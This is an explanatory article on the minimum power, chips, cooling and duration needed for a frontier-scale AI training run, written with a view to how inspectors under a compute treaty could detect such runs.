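# Minimum physical footprint of a frontier-scale training run

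## How a training run's power is calculated

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. It starts with a neural network, a program containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, whose values are arbitrary at first. The program takes in a stretch of text and predicts the next word. A correction step then shifts the parameters slightly towards values that would have improved the prediction, and the cycle repeats over a large share of the text on the internet. The calculations are simple, mostly additions and multiplications, and Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, attributes their number to the size of the model and the amount of data. People in the field call the largest runs of their day frontier runs. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent one at around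 10^26 calculations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every second, finishing them would take about 400 million years.

Companies finish a frontier-scale training run in months by spreading the work over many thousands of specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). Each chip handles part of the data or the model, and the chips exchange results over a fast network before each new step. The chips sit in servers, which are mounted in fridge-sized racks in a data center. Nearly all the electricity that enters the building becomes heat. In modern sites, a liquid coolant carries this heat away from the chips, and a second stream of water releases it outdoors. A run's physical footprint consists of the chips, power, floor space and cooling equipment it requires, and the heat it produces.

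Models generally become more capable as the computation used to train them grows, so some laws already use the amount of computation as a trigger. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. A treaty that limited large runs, or required states to report them, could set a similar threshold, and its parties would want evidence that did not depend on the word of the company or state under inspection. Companies disclose little voluntarily. When Satariano, Mozur and colleagues set out to map the world's computing capacity for The New York Times, they had to rely on estimates by outside research groups because the industry was secretive about chips, sites and electricity. Inspectors cannot see software from outside a building, but they can see substations and rows of cooling units. They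 therefore need to know how much power a run of a given size must draw, which takes only multiplication and division to calculate, and whether a satellite, a thermal camera or an electricity record would reveal it.

### From computation to power

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s, the number of these operations done per second, measures the speed of computation rather than the total amount.

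A run's compute budget is the total number of FLOP it uses, and its duration is the time from the start to the end of the final training run. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute whose public databases supply most of the figures in this field, counts only this final run in its estimates of training compute, leaving out earlier experiments. At the three companies for which Ostrovsky gives figures (OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai), final runs made up less than a quarter of research and development compute spending. A developer that carries out a run of 10^26 FLOP has probably used several times that amount beforehand, though perhaps in smaller runs and at other sites.

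The first formula follows from what the chips do. One chip working at a certain speed for a certain time completes speed × time operations, and many chips complete that many times more:

compute budget = chips × rated FLOP/s × utilisation × duration

A chip's rated speed is the manufacturer's figure for ideal conditions. It depends on the number format, meaning how many binary digits the chip uses to store each number, since shorter numbers allow faster arithmetic. Training has mostly used 16-bit numbers. *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, by Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, lists ratings of 312 trillion FLOP/s for Nvidia's A100 (2020), 989 trillion for the H100 (2022) and 2,250 trillion for the B200 (2024). The H100 has become the field's standard for comparison. An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one H100 at its rated speed, so a B200 counts as about 2.3 of them.

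Utilisation is the share of the rated FLOP/s that training achieves, usually 30 to 40 percent. The rest is lost while chips wait for data from memory, for slower chips to finish the same step, or for engineers to replace a failed part and restart the run from its last saved state. Utilisation seems to be rising slowly, by a factor of about 1.1 a year across the 22 models for which Epoch AI had estimates, though the sample is small.

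GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, offers a check on the formula. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data examined by the research firm SemiAnalysis. At their full rated speed, these chips would have completed between 6.1×10^25 and 6.7×10^25 FLOP. Bhatia estimates that the run actually used 2.1×10^25 FLOP, or 31 to 35 percent of that maximum, which is within the usual range.

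Rearranging the formula gives the quantity that matters most for planning a run:

chips × duration = compute budget ÷ (rated FLOP/s × utilisation)

The left side is a number of chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. For a fixed budget and a given chip, the right side is constant, so the run needs the same number of chip-days whether a developer uses many chips for a short time or fewer chips for longer.

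An H100 draws up to 700 watts. It also needs a server with ordinary processors, memory and fans, and network switches to connect it to the other chips. The power drawn by all this computing hardware is called the IT power. Cooling the site takes more power, and transformers and power supplies waste some. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. PUE cannot fall below 1, because the total includes the IT power. A site with 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power and a PUE of 1.2 needs 120 MW.

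Peak power is the highest electrical power the whole site must be able to draw, cooling included. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the American electricity industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI, measures training runs in the same way, and points out that a data center with a peak capacity of 100 MW will probably not consume that much around the clock. In symbols:

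peak power = chips × peak power per chip

Here "per chip" means the chip together with its share of the server, the network and the cooling. Substituting the number of chips from the earlier formula gives

peak power = compute budget × peak power per chip ÷ (rated FLOP/s × utilisation × duration)

Three of these terms belong together. Rated FLOP/s times utilisation is the useful speed of one chip, and dividing it by the power per chip gives useful FLOP/s per watt. A watt is one joule of energy per second, so the seconds cancel and the result is useful FLOP per joule, the amount of training that a site gets out of each unit of energy. The whole calculation then shrinks to one line:

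peak power = compute budget ÷ (duration × useful FLOP per joule)

The number of chips cancels out, so two sites with different chips need the same power for the same run if they take equally long and get the same useful FLOP per joule. Only a smaller compute budget, a longer run or more efficient hardware can lower the power. Multiplying the power by the duration gives the energy, which equals compute budget ÷ useful FLOP per joule. This is an upper estimate because it assumes the site draws its peak power for the whole run.

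### The reference run

The hypothetical reference run uses 5×10^26 FLOP on H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation, with 1.5 kilowatts (kW) of peak power per chip. It is the same size as the training run for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI still listed that run as the largest known in September 2026.

At 40 percent utilisation, an H100 does 396 trillion useful FLOP/s. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one chip-day yields about 3.42×10^19 FLOP. Dividing the compute budget by that figure gives 14.6 million chip-days. To finish in 100 days, a developer needs about 146,000 chips, which require 220 MW at 1.5 kW each.

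A shorter calculation also gives 220 MW. Dividing 396 trillion useful FLOP/s by 1,500 watts gives 264 billion useful FLOP per joule. At that rate, the compute budget requires 1.9×10^15 joules, or 527 gigawatt-hours (GWh), which averages 220 MW over the 2,400 hours in 100 days.

The figure of 1.5 kW per chip comes from xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, which had a peak capacity of around 150 MW when it held 100,000 H100s, according to EPRI. xAI expected to draw 300 MW after doubling the number of chips, the same ratio. The chip's own 700 watts are a little under half of 1.5 kW, which agrees with Ostrovsky's statement that less than half of an AI data center's power goes to the chips. With a PUE of 1.2, the IT power of the reference run would be about 183 MW.

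The least certain input to the 220 MW figure is utilisation, and 40 percent is at the favourable end of the usual range. At 30 percent, the same run needs 195,000 chips and 293 MW. Power per chip is also uncertain but matters less. In its estimate of the resources behind Grok 4, Epoch AI multiplies the H100's 700 watts by 2.03 for other hardware and by a PUE of 1.2. This comes to 1.7 kW per chip at peak, which would raise the reference run to about 250 MW. A fair estimate for the example is therefore somewhere between 200 and 300 MW.

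The Grok 4 estimate differs more from the reference run in energy. Epoch AI estimates 310 GWh for a run of the same nominal size, against 527 GWh for the reference run. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI uses average power draw, while the reference run uses rated draw. Equipment seldom runs at its maximum, and Epoch AI assumes that average draw during training is about three quarters of the peak. This lowers its figure from 1.7 kW to 1.28 kW per chip, whereas the reference run counts the full 1.5 kW for every hour.

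Most of the difference comes from the chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, while 14.6 million chip-days are 351 million hours. To perform 5×10^26 FLOP in 246 million hours, each chip must have averaged about 565 trillion useful FLOP/s, which is 57 percent of the H100's 16-bit rating and well above normal utilisation. The reason may be the number format, since an H100 performs 8-bit arithmetic at twice its 16-bit speed. Against the 8-bit rating, 565 trillion FLOP/s is a normal 29 percent, so both the FLOP and chip-hour estimates can be right if xAI did much of the work in 8-bit numbers. But the estimates may also be wrong, since Epoch AI warns that they rest largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

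A developer has to size the grid connection, transformers and cooling plant for peak power, so an inspector who looked at the equipment or its permits would find capacity for 220 MW. An electricity meter or a thermal image would reflect what the site is drawing at the time. If the three-quarters rule holds, the reference run would draw about 165 MW on average and use 395 GWh over its 100 days.

### Frontier runs and sites in late 2026

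The reference run was at the frontier in the middle of 2025. The table sets it among real ones.

| Run | Release | Compute budget (FLOP) | Chips | Peak power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | about 25,000 A100 | 22 MW |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | about 4×10^26 | at least 100,000 H100 | about 150 MW |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5×10^26 | at least 100,000 H100 | at least 150 MW |
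| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | nearly 10^27 | over 100,000 Blackwell | about 300 MW (calculated) |

The power figures for the first three runs come from EPRI. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's database to pass 10^26 FLOP. If the trend holds, about 30 models will have passed that threshold by the start of 2027.

GPT-6 Astra has the highest published estimate of training compute. Bhatia puts it at nearly 10^27 operations, more than fifty million times the figure for OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018, and adds that such numbers are estimates because the large companies give no details. The hardware is better documented. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, who put the number at roughly 100,000 or more Grace Blackwell chips, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who called it the company's first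 run on more than 100,000 GPUs. These figures are consistent with Bhatia's estimate, because at the B200's rated speed and 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 chips need about 129 days for 10^27 FLOP, a normal length for a frontier run.

The run's power is inferred from its chip count. EPRI describes OpenAI's planned site at Abilene, Texas, as a 1.2-gigawatt (GW) data center for 400,000 Blackwell chips, or 3 kW per chip with everything included. At that ratio, 100,000 chips would need about 300 MW. The true figure could be lower, because a planned site may well include spare capacity, or higher, because the chip count is given only as "more than 100,000".

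Even 10^27 FLOP is below the long-term trend. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six. Extrapolating from Grok 3's training compute in February 2025 at the low rate of fourfold a year gives about 5×10^27 FLOP by December 2026. No published estimate of an actual run comes near this extrapolation. Either the largest runs have fallen behind the trend, or a developer has completed a bigger one without disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate it. Developers have departed from the trend before. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI attributes partly to market pressure to release quickly. A verification regime meant to cover the frontier at the end of 2026 should allow for runs of two to ten times the reference budget.

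Power has grown more slowly than computation because hardware has become more efficient and runs have become longer. Peak power is the compute budget divided by the run's duration and by useful FLOP per joule, so its growth factor is the budget's growth factor divided by the growth factors of duration and efficiency. EPRI estimates that compute has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. Through 2030, it assumes that hardware efficiency will improve by 33 to 52 percent a year and that runs will lengthen by 10 to 20 percent a year. Dividing 4.2 by 1.33 and 1.10 gives a growth factor for power of 2.9 a year, and dividing it by 1.52 and 1.20 gives 2.3. The observed factor from 2018 to 2025 was lower, at 2.2, because run durations were growing faster, by 25 to 50 percent a year.

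On this basis, EPRI projects that the largest runs will each need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. Epoch AI's summary of the joint work gives a range of 4 to 16 GW for 2030. There is some reason to doubt the upper end, because the forecast does not model in detail whether anyone can supply that much electricity. It also mostly assumes that developers will respond to a limit on run duration by building larger clusters, although Epoch AI concedes that they might instead let compute grow more slowly.

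Data centers large enough for the next step already exist. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 MW of IT power in November 2026. Colossus 2, which belongs to xAI's successor SpaceXAI, follows with about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Abilene site with about 824 MW. All three figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch AI estimates that about 80 percent of such figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity, because some chips deliver more FLOP/s per megawatt than others. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

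The ranking lists the megawatts each facility could draw, but the owner may divide that capacity among many customers and jobs, such as training, experiments and inference (answering users' requests with a finished model). Abilene's capacity in November 2026 was about a million H100-equivalents, enough for six simultaneous 100-day reference runs. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, then the largest, could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month. A gigawatt site can therefore support a very large run, but its existence doesn't show that one is under way.

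Company totals are an equally poor guide to a single run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts OpenAI's capacity across all its rented sites at 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, probably counted as IT power. GPT-4's 22 MW was roughly a tenth of the 2023 figure. A run can also extend beyond the site an inspector is looking at. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses at once, and EPRI reports that developers have synchronized data centers 15 to 50 miles apart to work on the same model. For such a run, the formula gives the combined power of all the sites, and any one site may draw only a fraction of that.

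## What changes and what stays the same when a run is stretched

A developer with a fixed compute budget and chip type can still choose how long the run takes. The table gives figures for four durations of the reference run, assuming 40 percent utilisation and 1.5 kW per chip throughout.

| Duration | Chips | Peak power | Chip-days | Energy at full draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 488,000 | 730 MW | 14.6 million | 527 GWh |
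| 100 days | 146,000 | 220 MW | 14.6 million | 527 GWh |
| 1 year | 40,000 | 60 MW | 14.6 million | 527 GWh |
| 3 years | 13,400 | 20 MW | 14.6 million | 527 GWh |

Peak power is inversely proportional to duration, so a run that takes twice as long needs half the power. The reductions are large at first and then shrink. Starting from a 30-day run, lowering peak power by one megawatt takes one extra hour. From 100 days it takes 11 hours, from one year it takes six days, and from three years it takes eight weeks. Lengthening the run from 30 days to a year lowers peak power by 670 MW, and adding two more years lowers it by only another 40 MW.

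Stretching a run leaves its total chip-days and energy use unchanged. Fewer chips work for proportionally longer, performing the same number of operations with the same energy per operation. The site therefore releases the same total heat, but more slowly.

Stretching a run reduces the number of chips a developer has to acquire. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of discarded GPUs, puts the second-hand price of an H100 at $18,500. At that price, the chips alone would cost about $9 billion for the 30-day run and $250 million for the three-year run. The cheaper cluster is busy for three years, however, whereas the owner of 488,000 chips can move them to other work after a month. EPRI expects owners to do that, because clusters cost too much to leave idle. A developer who rents chips by the hour pays for 351 million chip-hours either way, as long as the hourly price stays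 the same. A cap on the number of chips at a site therefore limits how fast a run can go, but it limits the size of the run only if something also limits the duration.

### Whether memory sets a minimum

The chips have to hold the model while they train it, so memory limits how far a developer can shrink the cluster, even though a single H100 could on paper do all the computation in 40,000 years. A common recipe needs 16 bytes of memory for each parameter: 2 for a working copy, 2 for the latest correction, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages that smooth the corrections from step to step.

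Models with 2 trillion parameters exist. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's engineers traced a fault in one such model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model of that size takes up 32 terabytes (TB). An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so 400 of them could hold the model. They would need only 0.6 MW, but they would take a century to complete the reference run.

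The 16-byte figure agrees fairly well with a real run. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training a 102-billion-parameter model on 480 B200 chips in late 2025, using Lablup's cluster software. Each saved copy of the training state was 1,295 GB, or 12.7 bytes per parameter. A saved copy needs only the high-precision parameters and the running averages, which take up 12 of the 16 bytes in the recipe above.

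Four hundred chips is still too few to train comfortably, because chips also need memory for the intermediate results of each calculation. The engineers in Lablup's account spread each copy of the model over 80 B200s, which together have 15.4 TB of memory, about nine times what 16 bytes per parameter would require. With the same margin, a 2-trillion-parameter model would need some 3,800 H100s, and the reference run would take more than ten years. The number is similar at Meta, where Salpekar and colleagues divide roughly 98,000 GPUs into 10 to 20 groups, each with a full copy of the model, so each copy uses at least 4,900 GPUs. A cluster of 4,900 H100s would take eight years to complete the reference run.

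Even these figures could be lowered. Meta's engineers save chip memory by keeping the running averages in the servers' ordinary memory and fetching them when needed, which takes about 60 milliseconds per gigabyte. With 400 chips, each would spend 2.4 seconds per training step fetching 40 GB. That delay would hardly matter, because steps on so small a cluster would last far longer. Any cluster that could finish the reference run within a few years has more than enough memory for the model, so time sets a much higher minimum cluster size than memory does.

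### Interruptions

The chips in a training run usually work in lockstep. When one fails, all of them stop, and the run restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. Stretching a run from a few months to several years with proportionally fewer chips should leave the total number of failures about the same, because the run uses the same number of chip-hours, provided the failure rate per chip-hour doesn't change.

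*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, and attributes about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The cluster did 21.2 million chip-hours of work in that time, so there was roughly one interruption per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the reference run's 351 million chip-hours would bring about 7,000 interruptions whether the run lasted 30 days or three years, though they would be further apart in a longer run on a smaller cluster.

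The gap matters because of the work lost at each stop. Frequent checkpoints take time to save, while infrequent ones mean that more work has to be repeated after a failure. A standard result, the Young/Daly model, gives the best compromise:

best interval between checkpoints = √(2 × saving time × average gap between interruptions)

At that interval, the share of time lost to saving and repeated work is

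share lost = √(2 × saving time ÷ average gap between interruptions)

Lablup estimated that each save took 18 seconds for most of its run. The next table applies that figure and Llama 3's interruption rate to the reference run.

| Duration | Chips | Average gap between interruptions | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 488,000 | 6 minutes | 31% |
| 100 days | 146,000 | 21 minutes | 17% |
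| 1 year | 40,000 | 76 minutes | 9% |
| 3 years | 13,400 | 3.8 hours | 5% |

These losses exclude the restart, which also takes longer on a large cluster. Salpekar and colleagues found that reconnecting the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. At around 100,000 GPUs, a failure occurred every 18 minutes and a full restart took up to 10, which could leave only 8 minutes of useful work, or 44 percent of the time. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on useful work.

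Meta's remedy for the largest clusters is to restart only the group of chips that contains the fault while the other groups keep running. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised useful time to 80 percent. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* is more optimistic and argues that keeping checkpoints in GPU memory would allow training on millions of GPUs. Memory is much faster than storage, so checkpoints would take less time to save, which by the Young/Daly formula reduces the time lost. Only the fast runs depend on such techniques. With 488,000 chips and ordinary 10-minute restarts, the next failure would usually arrive before the previous restart had finished. Clusters of 13,400 or 40,000 chips are close to sizes that Meta has already run with ordinary restarts and small losses.

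The constant 14.6 million chip-days in the first table is therefore an approximation. The table assumes 40 percent utilisation for every duration, but utilisation includes time lost to stoppages, and a 30-day run would probably fall short of that figure. It would need more chips and more power than the table gives, while the longest runs might need slightly less. Communication between chips can also lower utilisation in shorter runs, because they use more chips. In Lablup's account, going from 16 servers to 60 reduced training speed, presumably per chip, by 22 percent until the engineers retuned the software.

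Llama 3's failure rate is also only one measurement, and later clusters have had both lower and higher rates. Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on their 32,000-GPU job. With the usual eight GPUs per server, this is one per 83,000 chip-hours, an improvement they credit partly to removing faulty chips quickly. The failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs is one per 30,000 chip-hours, so the rate per chip seems to rise with cluster size. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites an estimate consistent with the 18-minute figure, that a job on 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour even if each network link failed only once in five years.

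Newer chips are not clearly more reliable than older ones. On Lablup's 480 B200s, training ended abnormally once every 56 hours on average, or once per 27,000 chip-hours, although this count includes some stops by operators. *SIGMA* (2025) reports frequent disruptions in the early life of newly introduced AI chips. *Leto* (2026) cites a production study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as the older A100s, possibly because they have more memory. Meta's best and worst rates imply 4,000 and 12,000 interruptions for the reference run. Anywhere in that range, a slow run is no harder to complete than a fast one.

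### Wear over several years

Many interruptions leave the hardware usable, so they don't count as permanent failures. *Leto* reports that ByteDance resolved 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large training jobs by restarting on the same machines, with no reset or repair. In another study, of 256 GPUs, restarting resolved 73 percent of failures. Other faults clear after a reset or a reboot.

Direct counts of broken GPUs are low, though they come from small clusters. Cao and colleagues spent a year running 128 second-hand V100s from a data center, a chip two generations older than the H100. They logged 58 incidents and replaced parts in eight of them: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. The GPU failure rate was therefore just under 1 percent a year. That rate is somewhat favourable, because the team had stress-tested the chips beforehand and used them to answer queries, which may be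 gentler than training.

Lablup describes a GPU wearing out during training. GPUs have spare rows of memory that replace defective ones. The GPU, a B200, used more than 200 spare rows within a week and 254 in total, after which the server no longer detected it and the operators replaced it. If it was the only replacement among the cluster's 504 GPUs in 55 days, the annual replacement rate would be about 1.3 percent, but a single event is weak evidence for any rate.

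Higher estimates are common, but most of them don't measure permanent chip failure. TrendForce relays a calculation that puts the failure rate at 9 percent a year, or 27 percent over three years, by counting every interruption from Llama 3's GPU and memory faults as a dead chip. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, but these rates cover hardware in general and include many failures that the vendor could repair. Tom's Hardware reported a claim that heavily used GPUs last one to two years, or three at most, but could not verify the identity of the Google architect who supposedly made it. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces the quotation to an investor's social media post and suspects that it came from a service that pays insiders for interviews. He also notes that Google says it has eight-year-old AI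 chips in full use.

The best long-term record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 years of combined service from Titan's 18,688 GPUs and found that reliability depended on how well the machine removed heat. Cold air entered the cabinets at the bottom. Goedecke reads the survival curves as showing that more than 95 percent of the GPUs in the lowest, coolest section still worked after three years. After six years, the figure was above 90 percent in the best positions of that section and above 60 percent in the worst.

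*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the same study to estimate a much higher failure rate, about 0.3 a year, based on an average time before failure of 2.8 years. At a constant rate of 0.3, only 41 percent of chips would still work after three years, which is hard to reconcile with the survival curves even after allowing for the hotter sections. The average may cover only chips that failed, leaving out those that were still running. Titan also had an unusual history, with three rounds of repair work on its GPU assemblies and circuit boards, so its early failures may be a poor guide to failures in a modern data center. For planning, 0.3 a year is best treated as a pessimistic bound.

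The number of chips that wear out over a run depends on chip-days, just as the number of interruptions does. The reference run takes 40,000 chip-years, so it would lose about 400 chips at a failure rate of 1 percent a year and about 3,600 at 9 percent, however long it lasted. Those 400 chips would be 0.3 percent of the 100-day cluster but 3 percent of the smaller three-year cluster. At the pessimistic rate of 30 percent a year, the three-year run would lose 12,000 chips, nearly its whole original stock. Even then, the developer would need about 25,000 chips in total, fewer than the 40,000 required to start a one-year run. The three-year figure would be higher if chips failed more often as they aged. Replacements don't increase peak power, since each one takes the place of a chip that has stopped working.

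Spare machines that stay switched on add to the run's footprint. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs. Its GPU servers were available 99.5 percent of the time, equivalent to seven minutes of downtime a day. They simulated larger systems and projected that operators would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cover failures. Lablup's cluster was at the low end, with 3 spare servers for 60 in use. With 5 to 20 percent extra capacity, the three-year reference run would need 14,000 to 16,000 chips and have a peak power of 21 to 24 MW.

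## How long a run can usefully last

A three-year run is technically feasible despite failures and wear, but a rival that starts two years later may overtake it by using better chips and training methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues modeled this effect in *The longest training run* (2022) and concluded that the largest runs would probably last less than 14 to 15 months.

### Deriving the best duration

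Suppose a developer has a fixed sum to spend on chips and a fixed date by which the model must be finished. It can buy chips now and train for longer, or wait, get better chips for the same money and train for less time. If the computing speed that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, chips bought at time S are e^(gS) times as fast per dollar as chips bought at time zero. A run that starts at S and ends at T then yields

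compute per dollar = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

where H₀ is the speed per dollar at time zero. The best starting time is the one at which the derivative with respect to S equals zero:

H₀ × e^(gS) × [g × (T − S) − 1] = 0

The bracket must be zero, so T − S, the length of the run, is 1/g. Each day of waiting improves the chips by a fixed percentage but takes one day off the run, and the shorter the run, the larger the share that day represents. Waiting therefore increases the total computation as long as the run would last more than 1/g, and reduces it once the run would be shorter than that.

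The rate g is the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues used an estimate that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which gives a g of 0.281 and a best duration of 3.55 years.

Training methods also improve, so developers need fewer FLOP each year to reach a given capability. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying the FLOP by the efficiency of the methods. If a run keeps the methods it started with, the growth rates of hardware and methods add together. Epoch AI later updated the calculation with hardware improving by a factor of 1.35 a year and methods by a factor of 3. The natural logarithms of these factors, 0.30 and 1.10, sum to 1.40, and the reciprocal gives a best duration of 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

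By the same formula, a run of length L gets gL × e^(1 − gL) times the effective compute of a run of the optimal length with the same spending and finish date.

| Duration | Hardware and methods improve (g = 1.40) | Only hardware improves (g = 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 28% | 7% |
| 100 days | 71% | 21% |
| 1 year | 94% | 60% |
| 2 years | 46% | 90% |
| 3 years | 17% | 99% |

With both kinds of progress, any duration between 4 and 15 months achieves at least 80 percent of the maximum. A one-year run comes very close to the maximum, but a three-year run achieves only a sixth of it.

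Gottbrath, Bailin and other astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out a version of this argument in 1999, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They fixed the amount of computation instead of the finish date and asked when to start to finish soonest. The threshold is again 1/g, which was 26 months at the time because computing speed per dollar doubled every 18 months. A job that would take less than that on current machines should start immediately. A 41.2-month job finishes about three months sooner if its owner waits a year and then buys a faster computer.

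Their version suits the reference run, whose compute budget is fixed. If only hardware improves, at 1.35 times a year, the threshold is 3.3 years, so a developer who can afford 13,400 H100s should start the three-year run at once. If methods also improve threefold a year, the developer can get an equally capable model soonest, for the same money, by waiting about a year and then training for 8.6 months. That takes 21 months in total instead of 36.

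### What the result depends on

The basic derivation assumes that progress is smooth and predictable, and that the developer buys all its chips at the start and changes nothing afterwards. Sevilla and colleagues relaxed several of these assumptions. Budgets for training runs were rising faster than hardware was improving, which gave developers another reason to wait. Accounting for this reduced the best duration from 3.55 years to 9.1 months if developers had to buy every chip at the start, and to 6.5 months once better methods were included.

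A developer that can add chips during the run can spend new money as it arrives instead of waiting for a bigger budget. When only hardware is considered, the best duration then returns to 3.55 years. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues analyzed the case in which chips can be added but the methods stay fixed, and found an optimum of 10.2 months. Much of the computation in such a run comes from chips that arrive late, so starting earlier adds little computation but ties the whole run to older methods.

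These figures use the 2022 growth rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are rising 3.5 times a year. At that rate, and with the same yearly improvements in hardware (1.35 times) and algorithms (3 times) as above, the last case comes to about 6.4 months. Epoch AI itself estimates 8.6 months, leaving out rising budgets because it believes developers can add new chips mid-run with some engineering effort.

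Whether a run can also take up new methods matters more. A reader commenting on *The longest training run* objected that developers save checkpoints anyway and can resume from them with an improved learning method. Some improvements, such as better training data, do seem easy to adopt this way, because a developer can switch data from one step to the next. A new network design, however, may not fit the parameters already trained. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress, which would favour long runs. But a run that switches to better data has already trained for months on worse data, so even one that adopts every improvement gets only part of the benefit.

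The growth rates are uncertain too. *Trends in AI* reports that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, up from 35 percent in the earlier update. At the faster rate, the best duration shortens to 2.5 years if only hardware improves. If methods improve too, it barely changes, to 8 months. Estimates of progress in methods vary far more. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts it at about 1.6 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly the cost of matching an existing capability falls, puts it as high as 60 times. If hardware improves 1.35 times a year, the best duration is 16 months with the lower estimate and under 3 months with the higher one.

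The model fits developers that own their chips. Sevilla and colleagues do not expect it to hold for a developer that rents a small part of a large supply, because it is then cheapest to wait until shortly before the deadline and rent many chips for a short time. They also expect uncertainty to shorten runs, because a developer that cannot predict progress will hesitate to commit its money for long.

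### How long runs have lasted

Training runs have become longer, though few have come near these limits. Epoch AI has published durations for well over a hundred notable models. The table shows some of the larger language models.

| Model | Published | Compute (FLOP) | Duration (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1×10^23 | 15 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5×10^24 | 64 |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 3.7×10^23 | 117 |
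| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 95 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8×10^24 | 180 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0×10^25 | 100 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1×10^25 | 104 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5×10^26 | 90 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | July 2025 | 2.7×10^24 | 133 |

Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Longer runs account for roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If the trend continued, frontier runs would reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, though the interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029.

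Much of the growth came early, however. GPT-4 took about six times as long as GPT-3, but the largest runs since then have stayed close to 100 days. If durations had grown by a factor of 1.4 each year after GPT-4, Grok 3 would have taken about six months. Epoch AI puts the Grok 3 run at 90 days, and EPRI puts it at perhaps 120.

The longest runs in the table used less compute than the largest ones. Falcon-180B, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, took almost twice as long to train as GPT-4 with less than a fifth of the compute. LG's EXAONE 4.0 took longer than Grok 3 with less than a hundredth of the compute. These developers probably had fewer chips, so they accepted longer runs.

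There is little evidence from 2026. The blogger alby13 (2026) reports that Elon Musk said pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, takes about two months for a 10-trillion-parameter model at Colossus 2. That figure and the 129 days inferred for GPT-6 Astra are both well under nine months.

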